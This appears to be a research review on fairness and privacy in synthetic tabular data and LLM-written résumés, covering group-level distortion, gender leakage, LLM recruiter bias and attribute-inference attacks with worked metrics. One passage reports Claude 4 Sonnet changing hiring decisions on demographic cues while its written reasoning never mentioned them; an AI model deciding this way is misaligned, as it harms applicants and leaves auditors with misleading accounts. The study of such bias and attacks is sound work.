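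There is better evidence that high overall scores can hide errors in the differences between men and women. In the real data, women receive more diagnoses than men in early adulthood, fewer between about 45 and 65, and more again later. Ortuño and colleagues measured how far each synthetic cohort departed from this pattern. Among five cohorts generated from the same training data, the distance ranged from 0.25 to 0.64, compared with about 0.01 between different samples of real patients. The cohort with the largest distance had the best score for preserving relationships between pairs of columns. The synthetic data was also still useful for predicting kidney disease in real patients, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.73 for real data.

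### When a generator copies one group less faithfully

FairGAN changes the data on purpose. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, treat the real distribution as the target and ask whether a generator copies every group equally well. For each group, they measure how much usefulness is lost when synthetic data replaces real data. A generator has no disparate impact, in their sense, if

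|loss for group k − loss for group s| ≤ τ

for every pair of groups, where τ is the difference an analyst is willing to tolerate. This is unrelated to the four-fifths rule. A perfect copy of a discriminatory table would satisfy the definition and leak as much about group membership as the original.

Unequal losses have several causes. A generator has less data on a small group, and it may be too simple to represent a group whose columns have complex relationships. Noise added for privacy also obscures small counts more than large ones. In simulations, Andrey and colleagues found that the effects of small group size and complexity were cumulative.

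They then used US census survey data on nearly 490,000 people, with about ten white people for every Black person. The table covers two generators, AIM and MST, at the same privacy setting (ε = 10, where a lower ε means more noise). MST can represent only simpler relationships. *Distortion* is the average percentage of a group's records that would have to change for pairs of columns to match the real data. *Loss* is the drop in AUROC, in points, when an income classifier is trained on synthetic data.

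| Generator and measure | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model for everyone: distortion | 2.0 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| AIM, separate model per group: distortion | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| AIM, one model for everyone: loss | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| AIM, separate model per group: loss | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| MST, one model for everyone: distortion | 7.6 | 7.0 | 16.1 | 16.3 |
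| MST, separate model per group: distortion | 4.8 | 5.1 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| MST, one model for everyone: loss | 7.9 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| MST, separate model per group: loss | 7.3 | 12.7 | 15.9 | 11.6 |

Every method tested distorted Black people's records more. Some of the difference is sampling error, which is about three times as large in a group one tenth the size. But fitting a separate AIM model to each group cut the distortion of single columns for Black men from 3.9 to 0.5, so most of that distortion came from the shared model. If a shared model misses a link between race and another column, it gives every group roughly the overall rate for that column, which is close to the majority's rate. The weakened benefits table has this flaw, and its flag rate is wrong by 8 points for the majority and 32 points for the minority.

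Separate models do not always solve the problem. Each one learns from fewer records, so privacy noise does more damage. At the strictest privacy setting (ε = 1), separate models reduced AIM's distortion for Black men only from 8.6 to 8.1. With MST, they halved the distortion for Black men but doubled the loss in income prediction. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the separate models missed information that the classifier needed and the shared model had captured.

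## Gender and ethnicity in résumés written by language models

Some employers remove names from résumés so that a recruiter or a screening program can't tell an applicant's sex or ethnicity. But if a language model wrote the résumé, the name may already have influenced the wording. Leininger, Veit and colleagues tested this on German résumés in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026).

### Thirty profiles and forty names

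The German job-matching company Chemistree supplied anonymised questionnaires in which job seekers listed their skills, education, languages and preferences. Leininger and colleagues picked 30 completed profiles at random and paired each with 40 made-up full names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. Each man's name was matched with a woman's name that had the same surname, such as Marcel Popp and Ramona Popp. Every applicant was 40 years old.

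Each language model wrote one résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations of 30 profiles and 40 names. The questionnaires contained no employers or dates, so the model had to invent them. The 40 résumés from one profile start from the same answers, so any consistent difference between the men's and women's résumés must come from the name.

Leininger and colleagues then deleted the personal details and every other mention of the name. Because many German words for occupations have a masculine and a feminine form, they also replaced *Beraterin* (female consultant) with *Berater*, and both *Kaufmann* (salesman) and *Kauffrau* (saleswoman) with the single term *Kauf-mann/-frau*. This serves the same purpose as masking gender words in image captions.

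### A classifier that counts words

The attacker sees only how often each word occurs. Its input is a score called TF–IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives more weight to words that appear in few résumés:

score = (occurrences in this résumé) × (ln(N / n) + 1)

N is the total number of résumés and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs twice in a résumé scores 2 × (ln 4 + 1) ≈ 4.8 if it appears in 300 of the 1,200 résumés, and 2 if it appears in all of them. Leininger and colleagues dropped words found in fewer than ten résumés.

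A logistic regression multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the name was male. Training minimises

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The second term, the lasso penalty, sets most weights to exactly zero, so the classifier relies on a short list of words that a person can read. Leininger and colleagues chose λ to give the simplest classifier whose error was close to the lowest they found.

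The researchers trained the classifier on 24 profiles and tested it on the other six, repeating this for 30 random splits. They kept all 40 résumés from a profile on the same side of each split, which tests whether the clues the classifier learned work for new applicants. Suppose a model gives a nurse one job title when the name is female and another when it is male. If that nurse's résumés were in both sets, the classifier could score well by memorising the two titles, which would be useless for an engineer.

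The split did not separate names in the same way. All 40 names appeared in both sets, so the classifier could in principle have learned patterns linked to particular names. This is unlikely to explain much, because the gender classifiers used only about 5 to 11 words on average.

### Gender leaks much more than ethnicity

Half of the names were male and half were Turkish, so chance accuracy is 50%.

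| Model | Gender, accuracy (%) | Gender, AUC | Ethnicity, accuracy (%) | Ethnicity, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini) | 82.5 | 0.900 | 50.0 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7 | 0.915 | 52.1 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 63.6 | 0.683 | 50.0 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 67.0 | 0.754 | 50.0 | 0.503 |
| Qwen 3, 14B | 68.7 | 0.686 | 56.6 | 0.579 |

The open-weight Qwen models sampled each word from the 20 most likely candidates. Accuracy in predicting gender fell by about two points when they sampled from 64. Accuracy rose with model size but AUC did not, so the experiment doesn't show that larger models leak more.

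The most informative word was *Fachkraft* (specialist), which can refer to a man or a woman. For ChatGPT, Gemini and the 8B Qwen model, all 30 classifiers associated it with a female name. The main terms associated with a male name differed between models. For ChatGPT, it was *Fach-mann/-frau*, which had replaced *Fachmann* (male specialist) and *Fachfrau* (female specialist). For Gemini it was *Profi* (professional), and for Qwen, *Sport* and *ergebnisorientiert* (goal-oriented).

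Leininger and colleagues conclude that the leakage comes mainly from subtle choices between neutral words. That is doubtful for ChatGPT, because *Fach-mann/-frau* is neutral only as a result of the clean-up. ChatGPT presumably wrote *Fachmann* for men and *Fachkraft*, rather than *Fachfrau*, for women. The clean-up merged *Fachmann* with *Fachfrau*, which ChatGPT seldom used, and left *Fachkraft* alone, so an openly masculine word could still reveal which résumés were men's. Replacing all three words with one term would remove this clue. They recommend neutralising such variants, but did not test how much leakage would remain. Gemini provides better evidence for their conclusion, since *Profi* can describe either sex.

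### What a single-word attacker can miss

A word-frequency classifier ignores word order and context. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, compared one with BigBird, a neural network that reads words in context, on résumés that people had submitted to US technology firms. They matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women of similar experience, education and skills, then removed names, gendered words and hobbies from the résumés. The word-frequency classifier predicted gender with an AUC of 0.75, and BigBird reached 0.82.

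They also deleted the words that BigBird relied on most. Its AUC fell to 0.72 after they removed 10,000 words and to 0.54 after 40,000. But they did not retrain the network on the shortened résumés, and an attacker trained on them might have used other clues.

A word counter can also easily miss a small shift in average dates, because it treats "2008" and "2009" as unrelated words. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. On average, the résumés made women 1.6 years younger than men and gave them 0.92 years less experience. Leininger and colleagues fixed everyone's age, but the models could still have invented different career histories for men and women. The gender figures are therefore lower bounds on what a better attacker could recover.

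### Why ethnicity left a weaker trace

Writers in German often have to choose between masculine, feminine and neutral nouns when describing a person, but the grammar doesn't require a similar choice for ethnicity. The questionnaires also recorded which languages each applicant spoke and how well, so the models had less room to invent details that hint at ethnicity.

When a model invents the whole biography, ethnicity can be much more obvious. In *The Silicone Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, only a person's name and that they were applying for a job in the United States. The model listed Spanish on 65% of the résumés for Hispanic names. It gave education and work experience in Asia to 15 of the 80 applicants with Asian names, but gave foreign experience to none with Black or white names. Armstrong and colleagues had deliberately chosen names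 that people were unlikely to associate with immigrants.

The German classifier may also have discarded weak clues. Because its method favors simpler classifiers, the ethnicity classifiers for ChatGPT, Gemini and the 8B Qwen model kept only 1.6 to 3.1 words on average. A classifier that keeps no words gives every résumé the same probability, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 even if many words each carry a little information.

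The words the classifiers selected suggest that ethnicity had some influence. For ChatGPT, 16 of the 30 classifiers selected *Muttersprache* (mother tongue), mostly because of phrases such as "Türkisch (Muttersprache)". The classifiers use single words, so they count *Muttersprache* the same way whether the language beside it is Turkish or German. For Gemini, 24 classifiers selected *Austausch* (exchange), typically from phrases about intercultural or international exchange. A classifier that used whole phrases might do better, but nobody has tested this on these résumés.

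### Names as stand-ins for ethnicity

The experiment used lists of Turkish and German names, not the ethnicity of real applicants. The 52.1% for Gemini means that a classifier could barely tell which list the model's name came from. It does not measure how well someone could guess the ethnicity of real applicants, whose schools, jobs and own writing may contain other clues.

Names are poor evidence of how people identify. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites a test of name-based classifiers on authors who had reported their own ethnicity. The classifiers were wrong for 55–75% of those who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but for fewer than 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. Names are better suited to studying how others perceive a person, as the German audit does.

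A name suggests more than ethnicity. Gautam and colleagues give the example of Kevin, a name that Germans associate with lower social class. Using ten names per group reduces the influence of any one name, but the two lists could still differ in the class or religion they suggest. If the models had written very different résumés for the two lists, ethnicity would not have been the only possible explanation. This problem affects the comparison between men and women less, because the two names in each pair share a surname.

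### Planting clues to ethnicity

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, instead deliberately added clues about sex and ethnicity to anonymised résumés. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a neutral résumé for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each résumé, five for every combination of sex and four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian). The versions differed only in their lists of languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. A Malay man's résumé might list Malay and the martial art silat, while an Indian woman's might list Tamil and classical dance.

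Tan and colleagues told language models, acting as attackers, to guess each applicant's sex and ethnicity from stereotypes. Their *macro-F1*, the F1 score averaged over the groups, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for sex. The table shows how Gemini 3 Flash performed when it saw fewer types of clue.

| Clues left in the résumé | Ethnicity, macro-F1 | Sex, macro-F1 |
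|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages only | 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

The average F1 of 0.130 is close to what an uninformed guess would score. An attacker who answered "Chinese" every time would have a precision of 25% and a recall of 100% for that group, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The other three groups would score zero, so the average F1 would be 0.10.

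Listed languages were therefore enough to reveal ethnicity. The test doesn't show that they were necessary, because Tan and colleagues always removed languages last. Without the languages, volunteering at a mosque or playing in an Indian orchestra might have revealed ethnicity almost as well.

These scores measure how recognisable the planted clues were, so they don't contradict the weak result for ethnicity in Germany. Each group's list of languages was almost enough to identify the group, whereas a real applicant in Singapore might list only English. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they drew the clues from common stereotypes.

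### From recovering an attribute to using it

Leininger and colleagues did not test a screening system, so their results show only what such a system could do with the text. If a program invited everyone the Gemini classifier labelled "male", its invitation rate would be 75 percentage points higher for men than for women, since the gap is twice the balanced accuracy minus one (2 × 0.877 − 1). The gap might be zero if the program looked only at qualifications, even though the classifier could still predict gender from the same résumés.

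Tan and colleagues tested decisions by using 18 language models as recruiters. In one experiment, each model compared a résumé containing planted clues with a neutral version that left out the section containing them. If the extra details made no difference, each version would win half the time, counting a tie as half a win. On average, the details helped every group, but not equally. The Chinese versions won about 63% of the time, the Caucasian ones 60%, the Malay ones 59% and the Indian ones 58%.

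In the other experiment, the models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and Tan and colleagues recorded how often each group achieved the top score for a job. The gap between the best and worst of the eight groups averaged 6.3 points. Chinese men ranked highest on average in both experiments, while Malay and Indian applicants tended to rank lowest. Men also ranked above women in all four ethnic groups when the models gave scores. This consistent order is better evidence that the models favor some groups than the gap is, because some gap would appear by chance among eight groups. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gaps.

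The models may have been responding to the clues themselves rather than to ethnicity. A robotics club, for example, could suggest technical skill. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with four models and résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese versions still won most often with every model, and the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but a model might still treat Mandarin as useful for business in Singapore. The experiment shows that a clue to ethnicity changed the decisions, but not that the models inferred ethnicity and acted on it.

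Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, came closer to testing that by changing what happens inside a model. They compared a model's average internal activity on texts about Black and white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the model appears to represent race. While the model screened résumés, they replaced each internal state v with

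v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the state's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were at 1 and 3, for example, the edit would move every state to 2, so the model could no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on résumés without names that mentioned either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. Before the edit, the models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. The edit shrank this gap, even though they had found the direction using texts that did not rely on colleges. This is good evidence that the models were using race inferred from the college, though not conclusive, because the direction may also capture social class or other traits that the models associate with race.

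The same study shows that recoverability alone is a poor guide to a model's decisions. Names were visible throughout its main tests, so race was equally easy to infer in all of them. With simple prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was below 2 percentage points for the four open models. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, gaps reached 12 percentage points in some cases, favouring Black and female applicants.

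Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic clue changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so an auditor would have had to compare the decisions to find the effect.

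## Inferring a real person's ethnicity from a released synthetic table

An attacker can use a synthetic table to guess the ethnicity of real people, even if none of its rows describes a real person. The attacker trains a classifier on the synthetic rows to predict ethnicity from quasi-identifiers, then applies it to a real person's quasi-identifiers, which might come from a voter roll or social media. The attacker doesn't need access to the generator or to real records that list ethnicity.

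Templ and colleagues demonstrated the attack on marital status. They made a synthetic copy of a public file that imitates a European income survey, then trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on the copy. The classifier predicted marital status in the original file with 82% accuracy. That figure means little without a baseline, such as the share of people with the most common status.

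Some scores for this attack count inferences from population patterns as a risk, while others count only what the generator memorised about a person, so the same table can look safe under one score and dangerous under another.

### Three scores for one table

Suppose the benefits office releases a synthetic table that reproduces its 1,000 files faithfully, and an attacker knows whether a certain person received a fraud flag. In the table, 43% of flagged rows belong to the minority, compared with 11% of unflagged rows.

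The *correct attribution probability* (CAP), which Taub and colleagues adapted to synthetic data in 2018, is

CAP = (synthetic rows that match the person's quasi-identifiers and ethnicity) / (synthetic rows that match the person's quasi-identifiers)

This is the probability that an attacker who picks a matching row at random and copies its ethnicity is right. It is 120/280 = 0.43 for a minority member with a flag and 640/720 = 0.89 for a majority member without one. The average over all 1,000 people is 0.72. An attacker who ignored the flags and picked from the whole table would be right with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the flags add 4 percentage points. With many quasi-identifiers, a person may match no synthetic row, and the analyst must then either score that person as zero or leave them out. A classifier avoids this problem because it learns from similar rows.

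RAPID, the score that Templ and colleagues proposed, starts from the probability g that the attacker's classifier gives to a person's true group. The baseline b is that group's share of the original data. The score for one person is

r = (g − b) / (1 − b)

A score of 0 means that the classifier gave the true group a probability no higher than the group's share, and a score of 1 means that it gave the true group a probability of 1. Templ and colleagues count a person as at risk if the score, r, is above 0.3, and RAPID is the proportion of people at risk.

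| Person | Number | g | b | r | At risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no fraud flag | 640 | 0.889 | 0.8 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Majority, fraud flag | 160 | 0.571 | 0.8 | −1.14 | No |
| Minority, fraud flag | 120 | 0.429 | 0.2 | 0.29 | No |
| Minority, no fraud flag | 80 | 0.111 | 0.2 | −0.11 | No |

RAPID for this table is 64%, and everyone at risk belongs to the majority. The attacker's confidence in their true ethnicity rises from 80% to 89%, which dividing by 1 − b converts to almost half of the possible improvement. RAPID also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.25, the 120 minority members with a flag would also count as at risk, and RAPID would be 76%. At 0.5, it would be zero. At the threshold used here, a minority member counts as at risk once g passes 0.44, even though the attacker's best guess would still be "majority". RAPID therefore measures how much more confident the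 attacker becomes, not how often the attacker guesses correctly.

Anonymeter, an auditing toolkit that Giomi and colleagues released in 2023, adds a *control group*. The analyst holds some real people's records back from the generator, then runs the same attack on them and on the people whose records it used:

risk = (success on people in the data − success on the control group) / (1 − success on the control group)

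The link between flags and ethnicity would help the attacker equally with both groups, so Anonymeter's score for this table would be about zero. The flags raise the attacker's chance of success by 4 points under CAP, and 64% of people are at risk under RAPID. Anonymeter's baseline suits an auditor who wants to know whether the release exposes the people whose records went into it, but the baseline leaves out harm from population patterns.

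### Group shares and fresh records as baselines

Templ and colleagues applied RAPID to the Adult data, with income as the sensitive attribute and a synthetic table from Synthpop, which generates one column at a time using decision trees. About 72% of people were at risk. Roughly three quarters of people in the data earn $50,000 or less. Even if every high earner was at risk, about two thirds of those at risk must have been low earners, for whom the attacker had only become more confident of the most common answer.

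A RAPID score can also be partly noise. In a simulation of 1,000 health records, Templ and colleagues varied how strongly disease status depended on the quasi-identifiers. RAPID was 97% when the dependence was strongest and still 25% when there was none. They suggest shuffling the sensitive column, recomputing RAPID many times, and choosing a threshold at which the real score exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. Without this check, an auditor using the default threshold could mistake an erratic classifier for a leak.

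Lautraite and colleagues used a more demanding baseline in *Neighborhood Watch*. They split a real dataset in half and gave one half to the generator. They trained one attacker on the synthetic rows and another on the unused half of the real records. Both attackers guessed each column in turn for the people in the generator's half, using the five most similar records they had. If the attacker with synthetic rows does better, those rows probably contain information about the particular people in the generator's half.

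The three generators tested, SMOTE, Avatar and Simulant, build each synthetic row by blending the records of similar real people. The table shows the percentage of columns for which the synthetic rows were more useful to an attacker than fresh real records.

| Dataset | SMOTE | Avatar | Simulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| AIDS trial | 100 | 88 | 28 |
| Californian housing | 89 | 78 | 0 |

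This is strong evidence that SMOTE and Avatar leak information about individuals, although counting columns does not show how large the attacker's advantage was. Simulant's low figures do not show that it is safe, because a generator that distorts the data makes the attacker's guesses less accurate, which can hide a leak. On the two medical datasets, a separate attack identified about 20% of the people whose records Simulant had used while wrongly naming 10% of outsiders, which is twice the success expected by chance. Lautraite and colleagues did not report how well attackers guessed ethnicity.

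### Whether one person's inclusion changes the guess

A control group gives an average over many people. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, measured the effect on one person at a time, with the same with-and-without comparison that Francis later described. In their version, someone else takes the person's place in the second set of records. The attacker's *advantage* is the extra success when the person's record is present. They also compute the advantage for an attacker who has the real table, and define

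privacy gain = advantage with the real table − advantage with the synthetic table

Suppose an attacker can guess a woman's ethnicity from population patterns with 65% accuracy when her record is absent. If the real table contains her record, the attacker can look it up, and accuracy rises to 100%. With a synthetic table, accuracy rises to 70%. The attacker's advantage over the 65% baseline is therefore 35 points with the real table and 5 points with the synthetic one. Publishing the synthetic table instead of the real one gives her a privacy gain of 30 points, although the attacker will still guess her ethnicity correctly 70% of the time.

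Stadler and colleagues also tested whether attackers could tell that a person's record was in the original data. Four of the five unusual people they chose were vulnerable, while five people chosen at random were almost completely protected, as Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023) recount in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*. Ten people are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the difference between the two groups shows that an average can hide the risk to unusual people.

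Testing each person this way means training many generators. In *SoK*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock compared groups instead, as Anonymeter does. They trained generators on 1,000 people from the Adult data, then had attackers guess the income category of those people and of others the generators were not trained on. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over three attacks, and the result of applying Anonymeter's formula to these figures.

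| Method | People in the data | People outside it | Gap (points) | Anonymeter's formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 | 74 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 | 50 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 | 41 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 | 6 |
| MST (ε = 1) | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Cell suppression deletes the records of people whose quasi-identifiers match fewer than five people in the data and publishes the rest unchanged. Rank swapping exchanges some numbers between similar records. Both methods publish real rows, so a large gap is unsurprising. TabDDPM, a diffusion model, produces entirely synthetic rows but had about the same gap as rank swapping.

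Synthpop and TabDDPM were equally revealing about people outside the data, at about 72% to 73%, but TabDDPM revealed much more about the people in it. An auditor who looked only at people outside the data would miss that difference, and one who looked only at the gap between the two groups would miss how much Synthpop reveals about everyone.

The results also depend on dataset size. On health survey data, the score of a random forest attack on TabDDPM fell from 75% to 48% when the training data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 people. For cell suppression, the score rose from 59% to 87%, because in a larger dataset more people share their quasi-identifiers with at least four others, so their records stay in the table.

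### Rebuilding a column from statistics

Annamalai and colleagues designed a test in which population patterns can't help the attacker. They pick a person at random and replace that person's value of a yes-or-no attribute with the result of a coin toss before generating the synthetic data. An attacker who knows only population patterns can't guess the value with more than 50% accuracy, so higher accuracy shows that the synthetic table contains information about that person's record.

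The attack, *linear reconstruction*, assumes that the attacker knows every value in the original data except those in the secret column. The attacker then looks for secret values that would reproduce the statistics in the synthetic table.

Suppose the original data covers four people, one young and one old in each of two regions, the north and the south. In the synthetic table, the minority makes up 48% of people in the north, 3% in the south, 51% of the young and 2% of the old. If only the young northerner belongs to the minority, the true figures are 50%, 0%, 50% and 0%, a total difference of 8 points from the synthetic ones. Every other combination fits much worse. An attacker can therefore infer the young northerner's ethnicity from these four statistics, even though none of them describes that person alone.

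With a thousand people, a computer solves the same problem as a *linear program*. If tᵢ is the estimate for person i, between 0 and 1, the program minimises

Σⱼ |rⱼ − Qⱼ(t)|

Here rⱼ is a statistic from the synthetic table and Qⱼ(t) is the same statistic computed from the known columns and the estimates. Each statistic combines the secret with two other columns, for example the share of people who are employed, married and female. The attacker then rounds each estimate to 0 or 1. Annamalai and colleagues improved the attack by taking only part of each statistic from the synthetic table, such as the share of women among employed married people. They multiplied it by the true share of employed married people, which the attacker already knows. This raised accuracy by up to 11 points.

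The tests used samples of 1,000 records. The secret attribute was sex in the Californian census survey data, and whether a call required an advanced life support unit in the San Francisco fire department records. The table shows the attack's percentage accuracy against RAP, a generator that adjusts synthetic rows until their statistics match those of the real data.

| Synthetic rows released | Sex | Life support unit |
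|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| 1,000 | 72.2 | 73.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4 | 94.8 |

Sampling error explains much of the increase. One real person among 1,000 can change a percentage by 0.1 points. If an analyst estimates a share near 50% from 1,000 synthetic rows, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which hides that person's contribution. With a million rows, the error is 0.05 points. An audit of a small synthetic sample can therefore badly underestimate the risk of releasing a large one.

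The attack failed against CTGAN, with accuracy near 50%, but CTGAN's tables were also inaccurate. Among the generators without differential privacy, Annamalai and colleagues found no setting that kept every attack below 60% accuracy and both measures of statistical error below 0.20.

The most doubtful assumption is about what the attacker knows. Annamalai and colleagues defend it by noting that agencies sometimes publish several versions of the same data, as the US Census Bureau does with one of its income surveys. They did not test attributes with more than two values, which ethnicity usually has. For these, they suggest running the attack once for each category, but expect errors to accumulate.

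### Guessing race, and who is most exposed

Golob and colleagues tested race, which has five categories in the Adult data. The score in *SoK* gives a correct guess more weight if the true value is rare. For a single column, the score is the same as balanced accuracy, because the weights within each category add up to the same total. An attacker who answered "White" for everyone would be correct for about 85% of people but would score only 20%.

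With 1,000 people in the original data, linear reconstruction scored 28.0% on average across generators, and a random forest trained on the synthetic rows scored 27.1%. With 10,000 people, the scores were 34.5% and 33.9%. The random forest is the simpler attack but did almost as well, perhaps because population patterns were useful here, unlike in the coin-toss test. Both attacks did much better than average against TabDDPM with 1,000 people, scoring 65.5% and 64.2%. Golob and colleagues did not report scores for the race of people outside the data, so it is unknown how much of the attacks' success came from memorised records and how much from population patterns.

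Throughout the study, which tested 14 attacks, the choice of generator affected attack scores much more than the choice of attack. In the main comparison on the Adult data, the same random forest attack scored between 16% and 52% depending on the generator. For any one generator, the three best attacks usually scored within a few points of each other.

The team also won a 2025 reconstruction challenge run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which used records from Arizona in the 1940 census. The challenge did not test whether attackers could infer race, because both versions of the task gave them each person's race and sex. The team's best entry scored an average of about 60% per hidden column against rank swapping, and between 19% and 23% against the other methods listed in one version of the task.

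When Golob and colleagues compared how exposed different ethnic groups were in the Adult data, the attackers also knew each person's race, along with their age, sex, education, marital status and country of birth. The attackers guessed nine other columns, including income and occupation. The scores below give extra weight to rare values. They are not percentages of people or of correct guesses, and are useful only for comparing groups within a row.

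| Method | American Indian and Alaska Native | Asian and Pacific Islander | Black | White | Other | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people (%) | 1.1 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 85.3 | 0.7 | 100 |
| TabDDPM | 8.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Cell suppression | 4.1 | 52.7 | 61.0 | 29.8 | 0.4 | 33.1 |
| Synthpop | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| MST (ε = 1) | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

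With TabDDPM, American Indian and Alaska Native people scored seven times as high as White people. Golob and colleagues explain that few synthetic rows share a small minority's quasi-identifiers, so such a row can point to one real person. This can't be the whole explanation, because the "Other" group is even smaller but scored lower than White people. The sample of 10,000 included about 110 American Indian and Alaska Native people, so a few correct guesses of very rare values could also have raised that group's score considerably.

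Under cell suppression, American Indian and Alaska Native people scored far lower than White people because the method deletes most records with rare combinations of quasi-identifiers. Deleting these records protects the smallest groups but leaves researchers with little data about them. Black people and Asian and Pacific Islander people still scored higher than White people.

The overall average for TabDDPM is 1.43. American Indian and Alaska Native people contribute only 0.011 × 8.4 = 0.09 of it, while White people contribute 1.02. If the exposure of American Indian and Alaska Native people doubled, the average would rise only to 1.52. An auditor who reports one number for the whole table will therefore hardly notice a serious risk to a group that makes up 1% of the population.

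### Distance to the closest record

Companies that sell synthetic data often use a check that takes less computation, the *distance to closest record* (DCR). They measure the distance from each synthetic row to the nearest real row in the training data, then do the same for real records they held back from the generator. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version that compares the 5th percentile of each set of distances. The table passes if this percentile is at least as large for the synthetic rows as for the held-back ones.

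The test can detect widespread copying, but a generator that copied only a few people could pass. If 1% of the synthetic rows were near-copies of real people from a small ethnic group, the distance at the 5% cut-off might barely change. Distance also does not measure whether the table links postcode to ethnicity. Adding $10,000 to every synthetic salary would move the rows away from the real ones without affecting a classifier that guesses ethnicity from postcode.

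Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 tables with three older generators and three datasets. In seven of the nine generator-dataset combinations, every table passed. They then attacked the tables to infer whether particular people's records had been in the training data, focusing on 100 unusual people in each dataset. In most combinations, the attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for a substantial share of these people, and for some it exceeded 0.8. The attacks worked as well on tables that passed as on tables that failed. When the researchers tested everyone in one Adult sample, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 20% of people.

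These attacks tried to detect whether a person was in the data, not to guess their ethnicity. *Neighborhood Watch*, by Lautraite and colleagues, provides a closer example. In a related check, the nearest synthetic row for 98% of the patients in the breast cancer data was not the one that Avatar had built from their record. That looks reassuring, but an attack on the same kind of release reconstructed 122 of the 449 real records almost exactly, and 80% of the records it proposed were correct.

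Distance checks can also miss privacy risks to particular groups. Golob and colleagues ranked 10,000 people in TabDDPM's training data separately by their distance to the nearest synthetic row and by how well an attacker could reconstruct their hidden columns. About a third were in the more exposed half of one ranking and the less exposed half of the other. People whom only the reconstruction attack ranked as exposed were more often women and members of racial minorities. The synthetic data contained no close copy of these people's records, but an attacker could still use it to guess their hidden values.

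### What differential privacy promises

The ε in differential privacy sets how much any one record can influence a release. A generator M is *ε-differentially private* if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

In the coin-toss test of Annamalai and colleagues, the two possible datasets differ only in one person's secret. The definition then limits the accuracy of any attacker, even one who knows every other record, to

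e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 90% for ε = 2.2. For ε = 10 it is 99.995%, which is almost no guarantee. Known attacks are much less accurate than the limit allows. At ε = 10, a differentially private version of RAP reduced the accuracy of linear reconstruction for sex from 87.4% to 49.0%, which is no better than chance. A stronger attack might do better, so this result does not guarantee protection.

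The predictions of voters' ethnicity from protected census figures showed that differential privacy's guarantee does not cover patterns that many people share. A differentially private table can still reveal that 90% of a postcode's residents belong to one ethnic group. Templ and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how well attackers can infer sensitive attributes even when a release is differentially private.

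Noise also hides population patterns, so it makes many inferences less accurate. Golob and colleagues tested six differentially private generators on the Adult data. Raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the attackers' scores by 5.7 to 11.4 points, while raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed them by between −0.9 and 3.4 points. They conclude that above ε = 10, scores are limited mainly by how complex a pattern the generator can represent. Low scores at ε = 1,000 are therefore mostly due to simple generators, and a more flexible generator might reveal more at the same ε. For comparison, the 2020 US census used an ε of about 19.6.

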